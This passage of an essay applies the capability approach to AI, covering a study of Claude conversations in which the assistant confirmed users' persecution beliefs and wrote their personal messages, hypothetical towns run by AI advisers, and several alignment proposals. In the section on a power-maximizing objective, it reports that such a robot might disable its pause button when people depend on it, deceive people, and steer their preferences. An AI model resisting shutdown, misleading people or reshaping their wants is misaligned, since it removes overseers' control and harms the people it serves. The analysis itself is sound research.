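Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. This definition is awkward here because alignment could stay high or even rise if AI-made culture changed people's wants and then satisfied the new ones. They say that we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare, but that requires a standard of welfare that doesn't change with people's wants, which a capability list might provide.

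*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the point about culture but argues that such paths still depend on misaligned AI, and that power-seeking AI systems are a much greater danger. But even a mild, well-meant change in people's values would raise the question of how to judge it.

### What users' ratings show about approval

The most direct evidence on whether people approve of AI influence that harms them comes from individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.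 Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose match on a four-level scale.

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the user comes to believe something false. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED".
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the assistant make moral judgments that may not fit the user's own values. Some people asked whether their partner was abusive and accepted the verdict without question.
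- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, and the result may not fit the user's values. The assistant wrote some people's romantic messages word for word and told them to wait three or four hours before sending the next one.

A transcript seldom shows someone's real values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation made distortion possible. A patient who relies on a doctor's judgment is similarly exposed to distortion, even if the doctor is excellent. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

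The ratings in the last two columns below come from a different set of more than 500,000 conversations, which users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
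| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

(The researchers found no distorted value judgments in the main set, but some in the rated one. The ratings for potential cover moderate as well as severe cases.)

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

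Approval is weak evidence that a belief is true. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so they saw no reason to complain. The women in Andhra Pradesh were in much the same position before anyone told them about their water.

Although the low ratings for distorted judgments and actions look more encouraging, they don't show how often people notice when an AI system leads them away from their own values. Users who had sent messages that the assistant wrote often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But that regret was often how the researchers identified these cases, so the low ratings aren't surprising. The researchers would probably have missed someone who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and was pleased with it, or someone who had gradually taken on the assistant's values.

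The high ratings for conversations with only the potential for distortion are also easy to misread, because many of these users may have been grateful for good advice they had asked for. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, only some users gave ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The ratings do show that potential for distortion doesn't put users off. A thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left someone better informed or truer to their values. Regret is better evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret doesn't show that all was well.

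The findings support much weaker conclusions about whole cultures. The researchers examined one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see anyone's values change over months. An assistant could also shift a culture by nudging 100 million people very slightly towards the same view of marriage, without any one conversation looking alarming. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

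Sharma and colleagues also use a different standard from the capabilities approach. They think people must discover their values for themselves, and they measure whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions fit their own values. They say explicitly that they measure what happens to a person, not what the person can do. A man who regrets a message the assistant wrote has lost no capability if he could have written his own. And a woman who acts on accurate beliefs and her own values could still lack something on the capability list. To apply the list, we have to ask what people can still do after their values have changed.

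### When people lose a capability and don't mind

Dora is retired and lives in a town where most people have AI companions. The companions are patient, funny and always available, and most of her neighbours have stopped going out in the evening. The choir has folded and the café has closed. Dora talks to her companion every day and says she is content.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can easily provide affection and patience, which people often struggle to get from each other. Once enough people rely on these systems, anyone who doesn't use them is at a social disadvantage.

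Dora no longer has a real opportunity to spend time with other people, which is part of affiliation on Nussbaum's list. She falls below the threshold whether or not she minds, just as Bela does with food. This kind of case is the easiest to judge with the list, because an assessor can count the clubs, check the buses and ask who would come to lunch.

Dora's lack of company is harder to remedy. A town can give Bela a meal, but nobody owes Dora friendship, and the council can't order her neighbours to stop using their AI companions. It can keep a hall open and run a weekly lunch. If nobody else comes, Dora will still be deprived of company, though perhaps nobody will have treated her unjustly.

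### When only tastes change

In another town, people have come to prefer songs that AI systems compose for each listener. Musicians still perform, instruments are cheap and the school teaches singing, but audiences are small. The residents can make and enjoy music as easily as before, so nothing has gone wrong by the standard of the capability list. Some people will feel that the town has lost something, and they may be right, but they will need an argument that doesn't rest on the list.

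Sahoo proposes an index that would detect a change here by combining four measures: how much popular culture people make themselves, how much of it is selected by people rather than algorithms, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse the resulting culture is. A sharp fall in any measure would trigger an official review.

Like the capability list, this index doesn't depend on approval. But it measures the state of a culture rather than what each person can do, so it could fall steeply in the musical town even if everyone there could still do everything they could before. It might be more useful as an early warning, since in Dora's town the figure for human contact would probably have dropped well before the café closed.

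How people's tastes changed can also matter. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, observes that recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, can cut people off from other viewpoints and so from other ideas about what to aim for in life. Residents who never come across human musicians can't seriously consider listening to them. This matters little for songs, but a recommender system that hid every way of life except one would damage practical reason. An assessor could check for this by using the system as an ordinary resident would and seeing how hard it was to find anything else.

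### When a skill fades

For ten years Elena has let an AI assistant write all her difficult messages. Nothing stops her from writing to her sister herself, but when she tries, she can't find the words. In Nussbaum's terms, she still has the external conditions for writing such messages but has lost the internal capability.

Sharma and colleagues think that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so hasn't been disempowered. The capability list leads to a similar conclusion, since people are owed the ability to get about, whichever method of navigation they use.

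Whether Elena has lost something she is owed depends partly on how secure the replacement is. If one company could withdraw the assistant or triple its price, Elena's contact with her sister would be as insecure as Vasanti's life was when she depended on her brothers' loan.

It also depends on what the skill was for. GPS gives a traveller nearly everything she wanted from navigation, but a letter written by an assistant may not give Elena everything she wanted from writing to her sister. People who cannot write have long dictated letters to others without losing their relationships. So if Elena knows what she wants to say and only needs help with the phrasing, she has probably lost little. She has lost much more if she doesn't know what she feels until the assistant suggests it.

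There is some evidence that people can become this dependent. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before almost every action and said things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone". But such users may have turned to the assistant because they were already struggling. To learn whether using it weakened their abilities, researchers would have to test what people can do without it when they start using it, then test the same people again some years later.

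The tests should also measure how quickly people regain a lost skill. If Elena could write a decent letter after two weeks of practice, she would be much closer to having the capability than someone who had never learned. This is a reason to treat children differently, since they may never have learned. The reasoning behind compulsory schooling would also justify requiring them to practise writing and arguing without an assistant, even if they and their parents see no point in it.

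### When the meaning of an item changes

In a hypothetical country, people used to say that someone was thinking for herself if she worked out an answer without being told it. After thirty years of AI assistants, they say this of anyone who asks an assistant and agrees with its answer. Nearly all of them can think for themselves in the new sense, but many may be unable to in the old sense. Testing their abilities won't show whether they can think for themselves until someone decides which abilities the phrase refers to.

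Capability theorists usually treat technology as a means and capabilities as the ends it serves. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that technology often changes the meaning of those ends too. He thinks our ideas of health depend on what medicine can do, and our ideas of social life depend on letters, telephones and social networks. If people had wings, we might come to regard flying as part of moving about freely, and think that taking away someone's wings violated a basic entitlement. On this view, the words on a list of capabilities stay the same while their meaning changes with people's tools and habits.

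Ratti and Graves (2025) agree in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that technology can change what people take a capability to be. Their example is affiliation, since social media have affected how people think about personal relationships.

Many such changes are harmless or good. A woman who works out her budget on paper is thinking for herself, even though she relies on the paper to keep track of some of the figures. But if the meaning of an item on the list always changed to match people's habits, the item couldn't be used to criticise those habits. Whenever a tool replaced an ability, the ability would be redefined to fit, and nobody would fall below the threshold. Coeckelbergh doesn't go this far, because he thinks interpreting a capability involves judging which changes are desirable. *Hermeneutics and the capabilities approach* similarly concludes that close interpretation of people's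 lives and a short universal list are compatible in theory but in tension in practice.

Breaking the disputed phrase "thinking for yourself" into specific abilities can reduce the tension. People who think for themselves in the old sense can notice when an answer ignores something they care about, explain why they disagree, and reach a different conclusion. If people who think with an assistant can do all this, the new meaning is probably harmless, just as using paper to think is. If most of them can't, they have lost the capability, even if they still say they think for themselves.

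Someone still has to choose the abilities, which takes interpretation, but people have less to disagree about and can settle part of it by testing. If a society makes it harder to remove an item from its list than to add one, it should also make it harder to adopt new definitions under which fewer people count as deprived.

### Capabilities that AI adds

The same list can also show where AI expands people's capabilities. An AI tutor could teach a girl whose village has no secondary school, and a system that reads text aloud could let a man who can't read understand a letter from the hospital. Live captions could let a deaf woman follow a meeting planned only for hearing people.

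AI systems could also undo adaptation, as the government programme did in Andhra Pradesh. A phone assistant might reach women whom no programme has reached, and they could ask it about their wages or a violent husband without the neighbours overhearing. The women might be less satisfied at first, and a company that judged its product by users' ratings might mistake this for a fault.

Whether people gain from a resource depends on what Ratti and Graves, following other capability theorists, call conversion factors. These are the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn the resource into a real opportunity. A bicycle gives people in the Netherlands many new opportunities but is of little use in a desert.

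They apply this to a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks. The algorithm used past spending on health care as a sign of how ill people were, so it worked well only for people who could already see a doctor. People with poor access to care spend less on it however ill they are, so the algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

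Ratti and Graves suggest that companies check their AI tools for such problems by asking which conversion factors the designers assume users have, and how the design deals with people who lack them. They imagine a tool that selects diabetes patients to receive healthy meals at home. If its designers assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, they may overlook people who are homeless. Staff trained in ethics or social science would look for such assumptions and discuss with the designers how to change the tool.

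This method suits tools whose benefits are easy to identify. A company using it first defines the relevant capability and then checks who can benefit, so the method alone would miss a tool that changed how people understood that capability. To catch such a change, the company would also need to record what people could do, and how they understood the capability, before the tool arrived.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has also applied the capabilities approach to AI. Its *Human Development Report 2025* puts people's choices ahead of what the technology can do, and describes the goal of development as enabling people to live lives "they value and have reason to value". In its summary of the report, UNDP says that AI can enhance or subvert human agency. The 2026 report is instead about damaged relationships among people and between people and nature, according to UNDP's preview,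 *Towards Peace with Nature*.

What people value and what they have reason to value usually coincide, but AI could separate them. A system that changed people's values could make them value almost any life without giving them any better reason to value it. Dora values her evenings with her companion, but while she has no one else to see, she can't easily tell whether she has good reason to prefer them to evenings with other people.

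Nussbaum doesn't let gains in one capability make up for losses in another, so a town that used AI to give everyone excellent health care would still owe its residents the ability to plan their own lives.

### Two towns with an AI adviser

Eastford and Westford each have 10,000 adults and the same AI adviser. It has access to each resident's history and tells people which career to follow, whom to marry and how to vote. In both towns, 90% of adults approve of letting the adviser make these decisions, and nearly all of them do what it suggests.

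People who live like this may still have practical reason, because it is a capability that people can have without using it much. A monk, for example, may have it and still let his abbot decide how he spends his days. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Whether residents have practical reason depends on whether they could form their own view, take it seriously and act on it.

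Researchers could find out, and they might discover that the two towns were very different.

| | Eastford | Westford |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of letting the adviser decide | 90% | 90% |
| Can get a job without its recommendation | Yes | No |
| Can describe a serious alternative to the life it suggests | 85% | 20% |
| Notice when test advice ignores what they said mattered most | 80% | 15% |
| Schools teach children to make decisions without it | Yes | No |

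The test advice in the fourth row could concern invented people, so that nobody married the wrong person for the sake of research.

Most people in Eastford, like Carl, have the capability to run their own lives but have chosen to delegate. Most people in Westford are more like Bela. They can't refuse the adviser without losing their livelihoods, and few could judge its advice if they tried. Approval is 90% in both towns, so we can't use it to tell which town has the problem.

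The percentages also don't show whether any particular person falls below the threshold. The 20% of people in Eastford who missed the flaw in the test advice may fall below it even though their town does well. Some of them might have done just as badly before the adviser came, since many people have always followed their parents into a trade without thinking about it. That would be a reason not to blame the adviser, but they would still have a claim to help.

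Nussbaum's list requires critical reflection but doesn't specify how much, and few people anywhere examine their lives very thoroughly, so it is unclear where to set the threshold. If Westford's council had to decide, it might ask the adviser.

### Partners and votes

Careers are the simplest of the three matters, because a resident who lets the adviser choose her job mainly affects herself. Choosing a partner also depends on who else is available. If 9,000 of the 10,000 adults will only meet people the adviser recommends, the other 1,000 have far fewer people to choose from. They have no right to a date with any of the 9,000, but the town could at least make sure there are places to meet where nobody needs a recommendation.

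Voting is different because the result binds everyone. A resident of Eastford who follows the adviser's recommendation could have voted otherwise, so she has kept her own capability. But the adviser determines about nine votes in ten. Whoever controls it could change the result of almost any election by changing its recommendations, and residents who ignored it would have hardly any influence, even though their votes counted equally.

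This would be less worrying if the adviser applied each person's own values so faithfully that its users voted in many different ways, if outsiders could inspect its recommendations, or if residents could choose between several independent advisers. Without such protections, Eastford has a political problem even if all the adviser's followers can think critically, because their right to leave that capability unused doesn't entitle them to make their neighbours' votes worthless.

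### What the approval is worth

The approval figure still has some use. If 90% of residents hated the adviser, that would be a strong reason to look for a fault. High approval is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A woman who wrongly believes the adviser has found her the best possible husband will approve of it, just as the users who had adopted false beliefs gave their conversations good ratings.

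Asking people again some years after they took the advice would help. Many unhappy marriages would count against the adviser. A lack of regret would be harder to interpret, because the adviser might also have shaped what people expect of a marriage. The views of residents who had lived without the adviser for a while and then gone back to it would be better evidence.

Approval may also give the town authority to keep the adviser. If 90% vote to keep it in a fair election, keeping it is compatible with the list as long as everyone can refuse its advice and still find work, meet people and have a real say in politics. The majority can't give up these opportunities on behalf of the other 10%.

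### Where the list gives no answer

Suppose Eastford fixes its remaining problems by introducing competing advisers for elections and helping the people who did badly in the tests until every adult is above every threshold. Suppose also that most adults still let an AI system choose their careers and partners.

A critic might say that a good life includes choosing one's own partner, even choosing badly. Many people share this view, but it belongs to a particular conception of the good. If Nussbaum's list is a political agreement among people with different conceptions, it cannot settle whether the critic is right. It protects the residents' ability to choose their own partners, but the critic would still have to persuade them to do so.

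The list also doesn't settle whether it is bad for the residents to become more alike. The adviser might guide most of them into a dozen careers and towards much the same taste in houses, music and husbands. As long as they can learn about other ways of living and have a real chance to adopt them, no resident has been deprived of a listed capability.

Nussbaum's list also doesn't fully cover Kulveit and colleagues' fear that humans together will lose the power to steer their culture, because the list is about what each person can do. Everyone in Eastford might have all ten capabilities while AI systems produced nearly all the town's stories, news and ideas. Kulveit and colleagues say a mild version of this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they think it would leave people less able to correct harmful trends. An assessor using the list would find nothing wrong until someone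 fell below a threshold, and by then the residents might have lost the skills and institutions they needed to change course.

Sahoo wants to act earlier, by giving citizens' assemblies binding authority to set the rules for each new class of AI system that affects culture before any company releases it. If people were consulted afterwards, the system might already have changed their values. Consulting them beforehand avoids this problem, but it gives great weight to the values they happen to hold when the assembly meets, and they may already have adapted to their circumstances. For example, a town that had always expected women to eat last might instruct its AI systems to respect the custom.

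## Standards for AI systems that do not rest on users' present preferences

A citizens' assembly sets rules for AI systems from outside, but the systems also need a goal. If the goal is to give people what they want, a system could meet it by changing what they want. Suppose Ana wants three meals a day and her household AI system can find only one. If its task is to leave as few of her wishes unmet as possible, it could fetch the meal and then persuade her that one is enough. This would have the same effect as the contentment pill, without anyone having to decide to give her the pill.

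In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that if we judge AI systems by whether they satisfy preferences, we cannot tell a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made a broader case against treating preferences as the target of alignment. They note that a system rewarded for satisfying requests across many situations has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

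Asking what people would prefer if they were better informed deals with only part of the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and Nussbaum on adaptation, and point out that a preference formed under oppression or addiction may be no better informed than the one it replaced. An AI system then has to decide which of a person's successive preferences to serve.

Kanwal and Tran summarise work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Systems that learn from watching people's behaviour favour the preferences those people had early on, systems trained on people's ratings favour their views after an interaction, and recommender systems favour what people want at the moment. Carroll's group also considered a cautious rule that allows only actions at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have.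 Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so a system following it would often leave Bela hungry.

### Measuring power instead of preferences

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, propose that AI systems ignore what people currently want and instead increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have. They gave a first version of this objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and tried it in a small simulation. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived a revised version from axioms and named Sen's approach as an inspiration. The AI system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so persuading Ana to want less would not further its objective.

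A goal, in this scheme, is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which Bela has eaten a full meal. For each possible goal, the robot estimates how likely the person would be to reach it if she had that goal, with a small deduction for delay. It then combines these estimates:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

*I* is the person's power in bits, and *n* is the number of possible goals. *C₁* is her capability for the first goal, from 0 (she cannot reach it) to 1 (she has reached it), and so on for the others. The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1 to make reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. The logarithm turns the total into a number of yes-or-no choices, so someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, and someone who can certainly reach any of eight has 3.

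A woman might have four possible goals. If delay is ignored, she could certainly work at the market or stay at school, has a 50% chance of getting a loan to open a shop, and cannot become a nurse. Squaring these probabilities and adding them gives 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 2.25, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is 1.17 bits. Making the loan certain would raise her power to 1.58 bits, while giving her a 50% chance of becoming a nurse would raise it only to 1.32. The robot would therefore secure the loan, even if she would rather become a nurse.

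### Combining people, times and risks

A robot that serves several people needs a single figure for all of them:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

There is one term for each person, and ξ (xi) sets how heavily the least powerful count. If ξ is 1 and people can reach their goals with certainty, each term is one divided by the number of goals that person can reach. Suppose Bela can reach two goals and her husband eight. The terms add up to 1/2 + 1/8, which gives 0.68 bits. Two extra goals for the husband would raise the figure to 0.74, and two for Bela would raise it to 1.42. So the robot would help Bela, even if she and her husband agreed that he should come first.

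The last step covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

*P₀* is the combined power now, *P₁* is the combined power one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A larger η (eta) gives more weight to periods of low power, so that the robot does not sacrifice one generation to enrich the next. *E* is an average over possible outcomes, and a larger ρ (rho) makes the robot more averse to uncertainty.

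The higher the *L* an action leads to, the more likely the robot is to choose it, but it doesn't always choose the action with the highest *L*. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

### What such a robot would do

In the 2025 simulation, a locked door separated a person from part of a small grid. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and was not told which one the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without guessing anyone's wishes, but the simulation had only one person and one obstacle. The other predictions come from mathematical examples and informal argument.

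Some of them are reassuring. The robot would ask people to confirm orders, in case they had made a mistake. If people make errors 10% of the time, the robot asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, because the later version also counts the delay from the first round of questions. The robot would also commit in advance to responding to orders in known ways, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

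The robot would also limit the number of options it offered, though perhaps not enough. In one example, the best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β (beta) measures how reliably someone picks the option she wants. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the robot offers 19 options, and she picks the right one only 53% of the time. With five options she would be right 83% of the time, and many people would prefer that.

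Other predictions are more troubling. The robot would usually keep its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might also disable the pause button if people relied heavily on the robot or were likely to press the button often. In a town like Westford, where residents can hardly manage without their AI adviser, pausing it would take away much of their power, so their dependence would be a reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down, which would give it a reason not to let people become so dependent.

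The robot might also deceive people. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both have accurate beliefs, one always reaches her goal and the other does so only a third of the time. If each wrongly expects the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. The robot's objective would therefore favor misleading them. Adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people might prevent this.

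Finally, the robot would be reluctant to let people give up their options permanently. It would hand over a pill that causes an irreversible coma only if the person was extremely unlikely to take it. In one calculation, the chance had to be less than one in a million. Few people would object to that caution, but the same reasoning counts against any irreversible choice that narrows a life, such as a binding religious vow. It doesn't count against Carl's fast, because he can end it whenever he likes.

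### Songs, schools and the choice of goals

One of the axioms requires neutrality between goals, so a person's power depends on how well she can reach the goals in the set, whatever they are. Under this axiom, being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy", which Nussbaum leaves off her list, counts as much as being able to vote.

Suppose a girl can reach two goals, and a robot can give her either a music player with fourteen songs or access to a school and a doctor. The school and doctor would raise her total to four goals, or 2 bits. The music player would raise it to sixteen goals, or 4 bits, if hearing each song is a separate goal, but only to three goals, or 1.58 bits, if hearing music is a single goal. Which option ranks higher therefore depends on how the songs are counted, and the formula does not determine that.

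This example is a little unfair, because schooling and health help people reach many other goals. A robot that planned far enough ahead would therefore often give weight to nourishment, health and education without having them on a list. It would be worse at weighting things that matter mainly in themselves, such as being able to grieve or play.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, by accident or through manipulation. They require every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, but this is a weak safeguard. In the curfew country, walking through town at midnight could belong to the broad goal of "being somewhere in town", which people can reach at noon. The measure would then not reflect that they can't go out at night.

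They hope to derive the set of goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This avoids collecting data on each person, but a model trained mostly on the writings of an adapted population might omit goals that nobody there pursues. Another option is to make every state of the world a goal. The model's designer then decides how finely to divide the world into states, which is much the same decision as how to count the songs.

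The goals could also come from a capability list, but the measure would then depend on a judgement about what matters, which it was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could also learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. That would make it a more useful assistant, but its measure would again reflect how people have adapted to their circumstances. If Bela seldom seeks a full meal, the robot would give less weight to her ability to get one.

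### How habits enter the calculation

In the basic version, Bela's power does not fall when she stops wanting a full meal. The robot estimates what would happen if she wanted one, which depends on the food available, the people around her, and how she would behave.

Adaptation affects this measure through Bela's behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's example model, people sometimes act to reach their goals and sometimes follow habits that reflect social norms. Suppose there is now enough food in Bela's kitchen, but even when she wants a full meal, she follows her habit of leaving it for others 80% of the time. Her capability for that goal is 0.2, which the measure squares, so the food adds only 0.04. A radio that she has no habit of avoiding would add 1. A robot choosing between the two would give her the radio, because her habit has reduced the measured value of the food. On a capability list,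 by contrast, her claim to nourishment stays the same even if she finds it hard to act on.

The robot might instead try to change Bela. If it could reduce the habit from 80% to 20%, the meal would count for 0.64 instead of 0.04. Bela might welcome this if she wanted to eat and couldn't bring herself to. But the robot would have the same reason to interfere if she believed that eating last was her duty. The formula doesn't rule out nagging or shaming her, except insofar as they damage her ability to reach other goals.

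Habits can also determine which customs the robot supports. In the driving example from 2025, a robot meeting one driver with no settled habit can commit to either side of the road. If the driver is used to the right, the robot commits to the right. That is sensible for traffic, but in Bela's household a robot might serve her last because everyone expects it and changing the order would start a quarrel that made it harder for them all to get anything done.

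A robot modelling an adapted population would also have little evidence about what people could do if they tried. Nobody in the curfew country has gone out at midnight for eighty years, so the robot would have to guess whether someone who did would find cafés open or be arrested. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn of "wishful thinking" in models of human behaviour and want independent researchers to look for such failures.

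### How far one person's power can make up for another's

The rule for aggregating across people strongly penalizes inequality, which is a moral position. Heitzig and Potham call ξ and the other parameters normative, and they defend their treatment of inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights.

It gives narrower protection than such a right would. If ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who starts with two options can make up for taking away someone's last choice, but gains to two such people can. Suppose three women have two options each, giving a total of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5, where a lower total is better. The robot would leave the first woman with one option if that gave the others five each, because the total would fall to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4.

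A larger ξ protects her against larger groups, but it would have to be about 20 to outweigh the gains of a million such people. At that value the robot would attend almost only to the least powerful, so Stein's complaint about how much others would lose under Nussbaum's theory would apply here too. Nussbaum's theory at least has thresholds where the special claim ends, but the power measure has none, so whoever sets ξ has to decide how much the worst-off matter at every level.

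The measure is therefore neutral about goals in one useful sense, because the robot does not tell an asexual citizen that sex is part of a fully human life. But the measure still relies on assumptions about how to divide up goals, how people behave, and whose gains can justify whose losses.

### What the rival proposals would do in Bela's village

Other researchers keep human judgements about value in the standard, which lets them rank schools above songs. They then have to decide whose judgements to use, for example when AI household assistants arrive in a village where nearly everyone, including Bela, thinks women should eat last.

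Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected by each AI system negotiate norms suited to its social role. In their view, a good general assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better, helps people make informed choices, and lets their values change without manipulating them. It would tell Bela how much food she needs but wouldn't push her to abandon her duties. It also respects people other than its user, so it might refuse to help her husband keep food from her.

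The villagers, however, might agree that a good household assistant serves men first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that majorities can overlook harm, and suggest giving more weight to the judgements of the people most directly affected. This works well when those people object, but Bela, who is the most directly affected here, approves of serving men first.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Heitzig, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick" models of value, which record why people value something and how their values fit together. In one such method, a language model interviews people about what they attend to when making a hard choice. A trial asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some who at first wanted it to quote the Bible came to care about whether she could talk to trusted mentors.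 Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow, and 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and result were fair.

An interviewer in the village might similarly find that people who say "women eat last" care mostly about feeding children and keeping the peace, which would allow Bela to eat. The method would help less if they thought self-denial was part of being a good wife. The method counts a change of values as progress when, for example, the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, but the villagers themselves would judge whether it did. Edelman and colleagues also point to a formal account of AI assistance by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari that defines well-being by capabilities and functionings instead of preferences. That definition would support Bela's claim directly. Heitzig and Potham avoided this approach because they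 thought the list of fundamental capabilities was too difficult to compile.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how AI systems may change people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would limit conflict between these layers, and also how much a person would regret the whole course of events when she looks back on it with her final preferences.

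Bela already satisfies both limits. Eating last fits her wants, her identity and her values, and she has no regrets. An assistant that taught her to resent her hunger before she could get more food would create the conflict that the first limit is meant to prevent, as the government programme in Andhra Pradesh did. The second limit has a more serious flaw, because it uses her final preferences to judge the change, and a successful system would have changed those preferences. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preferences to rest on accurate beliefs, avoid manipulation and leave people empowered, so a system in the village would have to be judged mainly by these requirements.

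Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They observe that people may prefer flattery to truth, so satisfying preferences can leave them worse off. But they decline to choose between theories that equate a good life with happiness, satisfied desires, a list of goods, or the exercise of human capacities. These theories agree in many cases. But if Bela is content and wants no more food, little may be wrong according to the first two theories, while a great deal would be wrong according to the other two.

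Laukkonen and colleagues also want users to choose the goals a system pursues for them, to prevent paternalism. Bela could tell her assistant to help her become a better wife, by which she might mean one who eats less. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good system to a doctor, who offers expert judgement and leaves the final decision to the patient. An assistant of that kind would tell Bela that she was undernourished, explain what this was doing to her body, and help her find food if she asked.
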